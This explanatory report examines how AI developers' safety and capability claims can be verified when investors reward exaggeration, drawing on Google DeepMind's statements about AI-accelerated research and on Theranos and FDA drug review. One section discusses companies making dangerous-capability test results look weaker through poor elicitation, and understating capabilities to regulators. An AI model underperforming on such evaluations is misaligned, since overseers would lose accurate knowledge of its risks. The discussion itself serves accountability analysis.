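# Verifying AI developers' safety and capability claims when investors reward exaggeration

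## What AI companies claim and why exaggeration can pay

Frontier AI companies, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make capability claims about what their models can do, and safety claims that a model's risks are low or that some precaution exists and works. Customers, investors and governments act on both, mostly on trust, because the company controls the models and test logs and employs the staff who ran the tests. Makers of drugs and medical devices have been in a similar position for decades, since large sums depended on results that only the maker could produce. Medicine therefore developed regulators, private certifiers, trial registries and other institutions to check makers' claims. Some of these institutions caught serious deceptions, while others missed them for years.

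An inflated claim is a statement about a product that goes beyond the company's evidence. It need not be fraud, or even a lie. A check can discourage such claims by reducing what the company gains from them, making exposure more likely, or making the consequences of exposure worse.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for its new model. One heading in the report reads, "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". On November 29 the Financial Times published an interview with the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor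 behind the laboratory's growing capabilities.

"Major factor" is a journalist's paraphrase. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu never uses the words "recursive self-improvement" in a direct quotation and gives no figure for how much the technique helped. Morris (2026), who interviewed him, reports in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic edition of the piece, that Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent jump in capability and the quicker releases to "self-improvement". But Kavukcuoglu also told Morris that nothing had changed overnight, and that bets the laboratory made six or seven months earlier were succeeding one by one.

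Read literally, the two statements can both be true. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process from research idea to finished model, and AI can speed up one part of it without shortening the total much. Faisal gives an example from 2025, when Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut overall training time by about 1%. AI can also contribute a great deal while the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose a laboratory used to gain 10 points a year on some index, but its researchers have used up the easy ideas and would now gain only 7 by themselves. If AI supplies the other 3, the laboratory still gains 10 points a year, and AI accounts for 30% of that progress.

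The statements differ on causes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). A month later its chief, Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement. Google released several more Gemini 4 models that autumn, so something may have changed in those weeks. Alternatively, Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely or with investors in mind.

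To choose between these readings, an outsider would need to know how fast DeepMind would have moved without AI. Estimating that requires Google's records of who or what did the work, how much computing each model used and which experiments succeeded. Google's published figures are consistent with both readings. The News International reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, and that about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

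OpenAI's progress presents the same difficulty. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed an apparent acceleration in OpenAI's training results, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. Two years of human research might have produced results at the same time, just as OpenAI fixed its training problems and had spare computing power. gw did not claim to know this, but called it "the null hypothesis to beat". Estimates are uncertain even when the evaluator has inside access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which had such access at Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

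### Five kinds of claim

Some claims are much easier to check than this one, and the easiest are statements of fact, such as that a company ran a particular test on a particular version on a particular date. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a system card, the report on tests and risks that an AI company publishes with a model. It states that xAI tested the model before release for its potential for abuse, among other things. In medicine, the blood-testing company Theranos claimed that it ran patients' tests on its own device, when it ran most of them on other manufacturers' machines. Dated logs, raw outputs and a laboratory inspection will settle such claims, but the wording still matters. xAI ran its tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", a version saved shortly before the finished one, and only xAI knows how much the two versions differed.

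A measurement is a number that a stated procedure produced. Argon scored 53 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their Covid vaccine was 95% effective, based on 8 cases among vaccinated volunteers and 162 in the placebo group. The best evidence for a measurement is a second measurement by somebody else, along with the settings used and a list of any runs the first tester discarded. Repeating an AI benchmark takes hours or days, while repeating the vaccine trial would have taken months and tens of thousands of volunteers. But outside testers need access to the model, and when Artificial Analysis published its score, Google was offering Argon only to selected users.

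A judgement can go beyond the evidence behind it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and disclosed that xAI had not evaluated radiological or nuclear capabilities. The company nonetheless assessed its models as "generally posing a low risk" of enabling malicious use, citing the strength of existing nonproliferation regimes. That may be right, but no test result could confirm it, because it rests on a view about how well governments guard dangerous materials. Purdue Pharma's original label for the painkiller OxyContin also made a judgement of this kind. It stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug, but Purdue had run no clinical study to find out. To check a judgement, a verifier (anyone outside the company's management who tests a claim against evidence) needs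 the full argument: what counted as "low", which evidence was used, and what result would have changed the verdict. Other experts can then judge the same material, and if they disagree, as they may well do, the reader at least learns that the question is open.

Some claims are promises about what a company will do. Many frontier companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The most important promises in these frameworks are to stop, or add protections, if a test shows a particular danger. Google made a simpler promise, to the Biden administration in 2023 and again under a G7 code in 2024, to publish reports on its models. Fortune (2025) found that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Drug companies make a comparable promise when they win accelerated approval on early evidence and agree to finish a confirmatory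 trial afterwards. A verifier can't confirm in advance that a company will keep a promise, but can check whether the promise is specific enough to break and whether anyone besides the company decides when its condition has been met. After that, the verifier can only check what the company does.

The last type of claim is the forecast. "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier," Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times, as quoted by Faisal. A comparable claim in medicine is a biotech founder's assurance that a drug now entering human trials will reach the market. An investor can at least compare that assurance with the base rate, which is that only about one in ten such drugs wins approval. The forecast about "defining the frontier" has no base rate, no date, and no measure by which it could fail. A forecast that has a date and a measure can be checked when the date arrives,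 and until then the forecaster's record is the best guide.

Companies do not label their statements as facts, judgements or forecasts, and one kind can be mistaken for another. The claim that self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's gains is a judgement about causes, though it sounds like a fact, and it would need a measurement to support it. A company that wants to exaggerate has reason to prefer judgements and forecasts, because hardly anyone can show that they are exaggerated.

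### When exaggeration pays

Let G be what a company gains from an inflated claim, such as a higher share price or a funding round on better terms. Let p be the probability that someone exposes the claim, and let L be what the company then loses, including any of the gain it has to give back. The expected profit from exaggerating is G − pL, so exaggeration pays when p is less than G/L.

Suppose G is $1 billion and L is $4 billion. Exaggeration then pays on average only if p, the chance of exposure, is below 25%. At 10% the company gains an average of $600 million, and at 40% it loses an average of $600 million. A check that raised p from 10% to 40% would therefore be enough to make exaggeration unprofitable. Halving G to $500 million or doubling L to $8 billion would each lower the break-even point to 12.5%, so neither change alone would be enough if p stayed at 10%.

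The sums in AI can be much larger than these. Morris reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October 2026, after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year. A statement that restored enough confidence to win back one hundredth of that loss would be worth $5 billion. This is not evidence that anyone at Google exaggerated.

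AI's speed may also lower p in a way that has no close parallel in medicine. An ineffective drug stays ineffective while a regulator reviews it, but an AI company that overstates its model in February may have a model that lives up to the claim by September. For example, Argon scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Google's previous model of its class, which had come out a little over seven months earlier. If a check takes a year, the exaggeration may have come true by the time it is finished, and the company can say that it was merely early. This applies to capability claims but not to a false statement that a safeguard existed in February, which later progress cannot make true.

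So far the company has borne its own losses, but a founder who sells shares before the exaggeration is exposed passes some of the loss to the buyers. Suppose the founder owns a fifth of the company. A founder who keeps all the shares gains $200 million from the inflated claim and loses $800 million on exposure, so the break-even chance of exposure is still 25%. If the founder sells half the shares at the inflated price, the gain is still $200 million but exposure costs only $400 million, so exaggeration pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If the founder sells three quarters, the loss falls to $200 million, and the founder breaks even when exposure is certain.

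A founder who has sold all their shares has only personal penalties to fear. If the chance of exposure is 10%, those penalties would have to be worth more than $2 billion to outweigh a $200 million gain. Few fines on individuals are close to that large, which is one argument for prison sentences and for rules that delay founders' share sales.

The model describes someone who deliberately cheats and accurately calculates the risks, but much exaggeration probably comes from people who do neither. A founder who sincerely believes an inflated claim thinks there is nothing to expose, and so puts p, the chance of exposure, at about zero. Heavier penalties will not deter such a founder unless they frighten the company into testing its claims before making them.

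The claims that attract investment can be exaggerated even when founders are not unusually optimistic. Suppose ten founders each honestly estimate what their product will do. Some guess high and some guess low, but on average they are right. If investors then back whoever promises the most, they will tend to pick the founder who overestimated the most. The funded claims will therefore be inflated on average, even though none of the founders lied. Early evidence helps because, unlike a fine, it corrects honest founders as well as dishonest ones.

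Concern for reputation discourages exaggeration. A company that has to raise money and sign customers again next year stands to lose more than one deal if it is exposed, so a model of a single claim often overstates how attractive cheating is. But reputational damage is part of L, which the company incurs only if somebody finds out. Reputation may also matter less in a race. Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero", and a laboratory that expects the winner to take most of the market has less reason to worry about its reputation in five years.

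### One capability, two audiences

In the simple form of the model, the company only exaggerates how good its product is. Frontier AI companies can also have reasons to understate it.

Kavukcuoglu's launch post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), presented Argon as a model for real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity and machine-learning research among the four domains in which the company's safety framework looks for severe risks. A model that finds software weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. A model that speeds up AI research offers investors a lead over rivals, but it also brings closer the point at which humans may struggle to keep up with what the laboratory is building. Because the same capability attracts money and triggers safety duties, the company has a reason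 to overstate it to investors and to understate it to regulators, which would exaggerate the model's safety.

DeepMind's two statements differ in the way this would predict. The safety report describes no significant acceleration, while the statement in the financial press describes a major factor. This is only suggestive, because an honest company that worded two statements vaguely for two occasions would produce the same difference. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the evidence as showing that it already has. "Imminently" is convenient for a company with two audiences because it sounds impressive to investors and triggers nothing yet under the policy, though it may also have been exactly what Anthropic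 believed.

Medicine mostly lacks this problem because a drug's benefits and harms are usually different properties. The maker wants both regulators and investors to believe that the benefit is large and the harm small, so it almost never wants the drug to look weak in a trial. But there are exceptions in medicine. For example, the maker of a wristband may tell the regulator that it is a wellness gadget, which needs little review, and hint to customers that it can detect disease.

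An AI company may sometimes want its model to look weak. A test for dangerous skills produces a reassuring result if the tester does not try very hard, for instance by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and Google's Argon report has sections on it. Anyone checking a low score has to check the elicitation too. Because companies address both investors and regulators, outsiders can easily compare what a company tells each group and ask it to explain any differences, though the company can make this harder by using vague wording.

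### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics think the companies' talk of danger is itself marketing. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology's inflated claims at face value and so helps to spread them. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which heavy regulation would hurt most. Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version and held back the largest, citing possible misuse. The announcement brought the company a great deal of attention. OpenAI released the largest version nine months later, after releasing several intermediate ones and seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

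The incentive model makes the charge plausible. A product that might overturn the world's security sounds like a good investment, so G is positive. The warning is usually an undated forecast, so p is close to zero.

But people who have no models to sell are also worried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for which its Chair has ultimate responsibility, is another assessment from outside the companies. Neither body earns more when AI shares go up, although both have contact with the industry. Companies' reviewers commented on the international report, and a government tester generally depends on companies for early access. Fortune noted that Google did not answer when asked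 whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro for such testing.

Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. If a company reports that a model has crossed a threshold in its own safety framework, it commits itself to more work and perhaps a delay, and it gives legislators who favour stricter rules a statement to quote. DeepMind also announced in its safety report that AI was not speeding up its research, which would be a strange choice if danger were simply good publicity. A cynic could fairly reply that regulators read 217-page safety reports and customers do not, but that would mean companies play danger up or down depending on their audience rather than always playing it up.

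A company's warning deserves about the same discount as its reassurance, and for the same reason. This means giving the warning less weight as evidence, while judging how likely the danger is from other evidence. A warning deserves more weight when the company makes a sacrifice, such as postponing a release, or provides a test that an outsider could repeat. Without either, a warning issued with a product launch is hard to distinguish from advertising.

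## Theranos: which checks failed and which worked

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip instead of tubes from a vein. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Its central claim was false, and several people and organisations could have found this out years before the public did. The case is useful for comparing checks because they differed widely in what they could see and what they stood to gain.

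### What the company claimed and what its machine did

Theranos began testing patients' blood through Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013 and eventually offered more than 200 tests. Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, told investors that Theranos's own analyser could run all of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint against Holmes (SEC, 2018) alleged that the device never ran more than 12. Theranos ran another 50 to 60 on other manufacturers' machines, which its engineers had altered to take finger-prick samples. It ran the remaining hundred or more on standard equipment or sent them to outside laboratories. The miniLab, a newer machine that Holmes showed to visitors, never tested a patient's blood in the clinical laboratory.

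The Edison, the device that did test patients, performed badly even on its 12 tests. According to a federal appeals court opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2026), employees testified that the Edison consistently failed quality-control checks, and Theranos's own later review found "a possible patient impact for every test" it had reported from the machine. One Theranos patient received a positive HIV result that two later tests contradicted.

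Theranos's financial claims were even further from the truth. The SEC (2018) alleged in a separate complaint against Balwani that he gave investors forecasts of more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, a year in which Theranos recorded little more than $100,000. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him Theranos had $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense. According to the SEC, three military contracts had brought in about $300,000.

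### Investors, directors and Walgreens

Private investors put more than $700 million into Theranos between late 2013 and 2015. Before investing, they usually met Holmes, watched a demonstration and received a binder of documents. In the demonstration, a technician pricked the visitor's finger beside a Theranos machine, either an Edison or a miniLab. The machine then ran a "null protocol", which tested nothing, while staff took some of the samples to another maker's analyser. The binder held reports on the technology. Holmes admitted at trial that she had personally added the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to some favourable reports.

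Investors had good reason to check Theranos's claims because their own money was at risk, but they also wanted to be allowed to invest. Lisa Peterson, who handled an investment of about $100 million for the DeVos family, testified that her team avoided pressing too hard because Holmes might withdraw the invitation. Google's venture-capital arm ran a better check at almost no cost. Its head, Bill Maris, said in 2015 that the firm had sent an employee to a Walgreens to take the test. The clinic asked for blood from a vein rather than a fingertip, and the firm did not invest. This kind of check could fail if Theranos knew who was coming. The SEC alleged that when a potential investor brought a doctor's order to the pharmacy, Holmes had employees remove any test that they could not run on blood from a fingertip.

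Pfizer knew more than any of these investors. It had studied the technology in 2008, and its representative testified that Theranos gave evasive answers to technical questions. The two companies had no meaningful dealings after that. But Pfizer had no reason to publicise a disappointing supplier, and an investor who saw its logo on a report would have had to call Pfizer to learn what it thought.

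The directors had a legal right to see anything in the company. By 2014 they included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the retired general James Mattis, who had invested about $85,000 of his own money, but no specialist in laboratory testing. They mostly relied on what Holmes told them, and they could hardly have overruled her, because her special shares gave her almost complete voting control. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, writes in his book *Bad Blood* (2018) that an earlier board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive in 2008, after two executives warned the directors about inflated revenue forecasts, but she talked them out of it in a single meeting.

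Walgreens's laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, was suspicious of Theranos from the start. According to Carreyrou, Hunter asked in 2010 to see the laboratory and proposed comparing Theranos's results for 50 patients with Stanford Hospital's. Theranos refused both requests, and when it objected to his questions, Walgreens stopped bringing him to meetings. Walgreens executives feared losing the deal to a rival chain, CVS. They were more reassured by a review from Johns Hopkins University scientists, who called the technology "novel and sound" after looking at Theranos's data but without testing a device.

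By 2014 Walgreens had some evidence of its own, because staff in its shops were taking far too much blood from veins. In August the two companies discussed cutting the next year's expansion from 500 stores to 200. (The SEC's complaints refer only to "Pharmacy A", but the details match Walgreens.) Walgreens did not announce its doubts, and Balwani kept giving investors forecasts that assumed 800 or 900 stores. Walgreens had agreed in late 2013 to bring forward part of a $100 million "innovation fee", so it risked a good deal of money and some embarrassment. It did not end the partnership until June 2016, and then sued Theranos for $140 million.

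### Magazine profiles and missing papers

Journalists supplied much of the evidence that investors relied on. The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages praised Theranos in September 2013, and Wired and Fortune followed in 2014. Fortune reported that Theranos "does not buy any analyzers from third parties", which was false. The writers had interviewed Holmes and stood to gain a good story, but they had no independent test results. Theranos then put the articles in its investor binder, where Holmes's statements looked like independent reporting. In December 2015, Fortune's writer, Roger Parloff, published a long account of how Holmes had misled him.

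Academic critics had no access at all and objected to that. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, wrote in the medical journal JAMA about "stealth research", which a company promotes in public but keeps out of peer-reviewed journals. Theranos was his main example. Eleftherios Diamandis, a clinical chemist in Toronto, questioned the company's claims in another journal that year. Neither could show that the Edison failed, and Theranos could reply that it was protecting trade secrets, as honest start-ups also do. Their articles did establish that the public had no good reason to believe the claims, which an investor could have learned from an afternoon's search of the literature.

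An outsider could also test the product without the company's help, since it was on sale. In July 2015 researchers from the Mount Sinai medical school in New York had 60 healthy volunteers in Arizona give blood to Theranos and to two conventional laboratories. Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the conventional laboratories did. The study came out in March 2016, when the company was already in serious trouble, but somebody could have run it two years earlier.

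### The gap for laboratory-developed tests

A company that makes blood-testing machines normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them to hospitals. This check is called premarket review. Theranos kept its machine, the Edison, in its own laboratory and sold only the test results. Holmes and Balwani argued that this made its tests "laboratory-developed tests".

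Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* explains where the category of laboratory-developed tests came from. When Congress gave the FDA wider powers over medical devices in 1976, hospital laboratories were making their own tests by hand and in small numbers, and the FDA chose not to apply the device rules to most of them. A separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), covers how laboratories operate. Under CLIA, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies laboratories and has them inspected, but nobody has to approve each new test before patients can buy it. By the 2010s, large companies were selling laboratory-developed tests nationwide under an exemption meant for small hospital laboratories.

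The SEC alleged that FDA officials told Holmes and Balwani in late 2013 and through 2014 that Theranos's analyser and tests needed clearance or approval. The two agreed to submit everything, told investors they were doing so voluntarily, and kept selling tests. The FDA had legal power to inspect and no financial interest in the company, yet Theranos sold tests for about two years before the agency intervened forcefully. In July 2015 the FDA cleared one of them, a herpes test, and Theranos could advertise the clearance. Inspectors visited later that summer, and the FDA classed the company's tiny blood container as an uncleared medical device. By January 2016, according to KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*, the company was using its finger-prick technology only to test for herpes.

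In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to close the gap. It would have treated laboratory-developed tests as devices, with premarket review starting in the third year and exceptions for many existing tests. The agency estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories. Trade and professional associations sued, and on March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down nationwide. He held that a device is a physical thing and that a laboratory test is a professional service. He compared testing to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which relies on a device but is not itself a device. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally rescinded the rule that September.

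The ruling might not fully protect another company like Theranos, because a blood container sent between shops and laboratories is still a physical object. But a company that kept its machine in-house would now have a stronger argument than Holmes did.

Congress may settle the question, though perhaps not in the FDA's favour. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would leave these tests under CLIA and require "reasonable assurance" that they work. The laboratory would supply its own evidence, which could consist of case studies, and outside review would be optional. In July 2026, CMS also asked for views on updating the CLIA regulations, including how laboratories validate tests that the FDA has not cleared, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*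 (2026).

The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents about 3,100 laboratory professionals and was one of the groups that sued, argued in its reply to CMS that CLIA and accreditation already produce good tests. It cited results from proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples whose correct values an outside body knows. That may well be a fair description of its members' work, but Theranos got round proficiency testing. Mark Pandori, one of its laboratory directors, testified that Theranos ran the proficiency-testing samples on other manufacturers' machines and patients' blood on its own.

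### Two employees, a reporter and an inspection

Tyler Shultz, grandson of the director George Shultz, and Erika Cheung joined Theranos in 2013, soon after university. They worked with the Edison and saw its raw results. In one experiment that Carreyrou describes, Edisons tested blood samples, 66 of which were known to be positive for syphilis. The devices detected 65% of the positives on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company's validation report claimed 95%.

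In March 2014 Shultz used a false name to ask New York State's laboratory regulator about the proficiency testing, and an official there replied that it sounded like cheating. Shultz then wrote to Holmes. Balwani sent back a scornful answer, and Shultz resigned, as did Cheung. Neither had much to gain from speaking, and Theranos's lawyers threatened both with legal action. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence, while his grandfather continued to believe Holmes.

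Carreyrou got his first tip in early 2015 from a Missouri pathologist and blogger who had found a magazine profile of Holmes implausible. The pathologist had heard more from Richard Fuisz, an inventor whom Theranos had sued over a patent. Carreyrou then found Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, and later Shultz and Cheung. He also compared Theranos's tests of his own blood with a conventional laboratory's. The Journal published its investigation in October 2015, reporting that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. The paper's ultimate owner, Rupert Murdoch, had invested $125 million in Theranos. Holmes asked him to stop the story, and he declined.

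The federal inspection system had already missed the problem once. In December 2013 a California inspector acting for CMS visited the laboratory. Theranos kept its Edisons in a downstairs room that, according to Carreyrou, it did not show the inspector. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to CMS describing what went on there, so the CMS inspectors who came that autumn knew what to look for.

Inspectors found that 29% of the quality-control checks on the Edison had given results outside the company's own limits, BioPharma Dive reported. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its deficiencies put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious finding. The finding was in hematology, a category in which only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had a deficiency, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. Theranos withdrew two years of Edison results. In July, nearly three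 years after the first patient at Walgreens, CMS banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory (FDAnews, *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*).

### The SEC and the criminal trials

The SEC sees little of what a private company tells wealthy investors, because selling shares to them is largely exempt from its disclosure rules. It sued Holmes in March 2018, 29 months after the Journal's article. She settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She gave up voting control, returned 18.9 million shares, accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company and paid a $500,000 fine (RAPS, 2018), which was less than a thousandth of what Theranos had raised.

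The SEC noted that Holmes had never sold any of her shares. She would therefore lose a paper fortune of billions of dollars if Theranos were exposed. She probably thought that was unlikely, or hoped the miniLab would work first.

Criminal prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with twelve counts each and tried them separately. Holmes's jury reached its verdict in January 2022 and Balwani's in July.

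| Count | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3 | Fraud on an investor, about $100,000 | No verdict | Guilty |
| 4 | Fraud on an investor, about $5.3 million | No verdict | Guilty |
| 5 | Fraud on an investor, about $4.9 million | No verdict | Guilty |
| 6 | Fraud on an investor, about $38 million | Guilty | Guilty |
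| 7 | Fraud on an investor, about $100 million | Guilty | Guilty |
| 8 | Fraud on an investor, about $6 million | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Fraud on patients | Dropped during trial | Guilty |
| 10–12 | Fraud on patients (three counts) | Not guilty | Guilty |

The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. The appeals court upheld both convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. In January 2026, Holmes asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence. By September, she had reportedly been approved to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

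Fraud law could reach Theranos's conduct toward patients, although Holmes's jury did not convict her on any patient count. Balwani's jury convicted him on all of them. The evidence against him was more direct, because he had overseen the laboratory and prosecutors linked him to inaccurate results and to the advertising in Arizona. Against Holmes they had a recorded call with investors and the added logos, which proved much more about how she treated investors than about how she treated patients.

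The compensation was more one-sided. The court ordered Holmes and Balwani to repay $452 million, of which $397 million was for twelve investors and the rest for Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway. It ordered nothing for patients. Arizona's attorney general had won refunds of $4.65 million for about 176,000 customers, or roughly $26 each. Under fraud law, harm is measured by the money lost, which for a patient who received a false HIV result was only the price of a cheap blood test.

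### Does access without a financial stake explain it?

| Verifier | Access | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | Staged demonstrations, company documents | Large gains if the claims were true; fear of losing the deal | Most believed; Google's venture arm bought a test and declined |
| Board | Legal right to everything; used little of it | Shares and reputation | Supported Holmes |
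| Walgreens | Presentations, later its own shop data | New business; fear of CVS | Expanded more slowly, kept quiet |
| Walgreens' consultant | Company refused his requests | Paid to find problems | Warned Walgreens, which sidelined him |
| Pfizer | Own study of the technology | None after 2008 | Walked away, kept quiet |
| Admiring journalists | Interviews with Holmes | A good story | Spread false claims |
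| Academic critics | None | Professional standing | Showed that published evidence was missing |
| FDA | Submissions, power to inspect | No financial stake; unsettled authority | Objected early, acted in 2015 |
| CMS, 2013 | Rooms the company chose to show | No financial stake | Missed the Edisons |
| CMS, 2015 | Laboratory records and a tip from an employee | No financial stake | Found the failures, imposed sanctions |
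| Cheung and Shultz | Raw results | Jobs and legal costs at risk | Told regulators and the press |
| Wall Street Journal | Former employees, own blood test | A major story; owner had invested $125 million | Exposed the company |
| SEC | Little until it investigated | No financial stake | Sued after the money had gone |

Whether a verifier had access and no money at stake only partly explains which checks worked. It explains why the 2015 inspection succeeded and why the investors and the board failed. But the FDA had access and no stake, and it still took two years. Pfizer had studied the technology and had no further stake in Theranos, but told nobody. Cheung and Shultz spoke up even though they had a financial reason to keep quiet. The Journal published against its owner's financial interest, with help from a man who had a grudge against Theranos. Google's investors wanted to make money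 and had no special access, but they got the right answer by paying for a blood test.

The successful checks all relied on evidence that Theranos had not arranged, such as a raw quality-control result or a blood test bought under an ordinary name. The inspectors of 2013 and 2015 worked for the same system and differed mainly in whether they saw such evidence. Exposure then depended on somebody who was willing to publish or had the power to act, and Pfizer and Walgreens fell short at this stage. A financial stake seems to have mattered more here than in finding the evidence, because it gave people reasons to keep quiet. However, this pattern comes from one company, and such patterns are easy to find afterwards. Frauds that nobody exposed might look different.

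Theranos was also an extreme fraud. Few companies stage fake demonstrations or put a drug company's logo on their own reports, and most inflated claims are milder. A company may choose the benchmark it does best on, or call a risk low on little evidence. An employee in Cheung's position might then see nothing plainly false, and an inspector might find that the company ran every test as it said it did. Theranos is therefore much better evidence about how to catch false statements of fact than overconfident judgements.

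## Government review before a product is sold

Theranos sold blood tests for about two years before the FDA intervened forcefully. The maker of a new drug could not have done that, because since 1962 US law has required drug makers to produce "substantial evidence" that a drug works before selling it. The FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough. People who want stricter rules for AI often propose copying this system.

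### How a drug wins approval

The company tests the drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, it looks for a dose that people can tolerate, usually by testing a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase 2, it gives the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients for a first indication of whether it works and at what dose. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and provides most of the evidence for approval.

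Several features of a phase 3 trial make exaggeration difficult. The trial assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a control group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment, so the company can't claim credit for patients who would have recovered anyway. Before the trial begins, the company also fixes the endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded, and usually discusses it with the FDA. Otherwise, the company could measure twenty outcomes and report the best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on each of twenty independent outcomes, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of looking effective on at least one.

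The company then sends the FDA the results for each patient, not just the averages. FDA statisticians run their own analysis, and inspectors visit some of the hospitals to compare patients' records with what the company submitted. This is unusual even among drug regulators. The European Medicines Agency has mostly relied on companies' own analyses.

For some drugs the FDA also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency in public and then vote. The vote does not bind the FDA, which either approves the drug or sends the company a letter explaining why not. A standard review of a new drug takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application.

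### Withholding the gain

On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib, the company's new heart drug, would be one of the most important compounds of its generation. The drug raised "good" cholesterol by 72%. Two days later Pfizer stopped a trial of about 15,000 patients because more patients were dying with torcetrapib than without it (93 deaths against 59 in the final count). The company lost about $21 billion of market value on the next trading day. Kindler may well have believed what he said. Pfizer learned he was wrong before it sold the drug to millions of people, because it could not sell the drug without running the trial.

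In the incentive model, a company collects the gain G first and risks exposure later. Premarket review puts the test before the gain. Suppose a useless drug would earn its maker $1 billion if the FDA approved it. By convention, a trial counts as a success if a useless drug would do that well only 2.5% of the time. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. Each attempt would therefore earn $625,000 on average. Thomas Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated the median cost of such a trial at $19 million, so the company would lose money on average even if nobody punished it.

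With only one trial, the useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing, so the expected payoff is $25 million, slightly more than the trial costs. Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus supporting evidence. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2014) found that the FDA relied on a single main trial for 37% of the uses it approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012. A useless drug's real chances are lower than 1 in 40, because reviewers also consider side effects and whether the result makes biological sense.

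A company can't sell its product until it passes review, but it can still raise money from investors. A biotech company can sell shares for years on the promise of a drug in phase 2 trials, and a founder who sells shares before the phase 3 results keeps the proceeds even if the drug fails. But investors know roughly when the results are due, which limits how long the company can exaggerate the drug's prospects.

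### Two routes for medical devices

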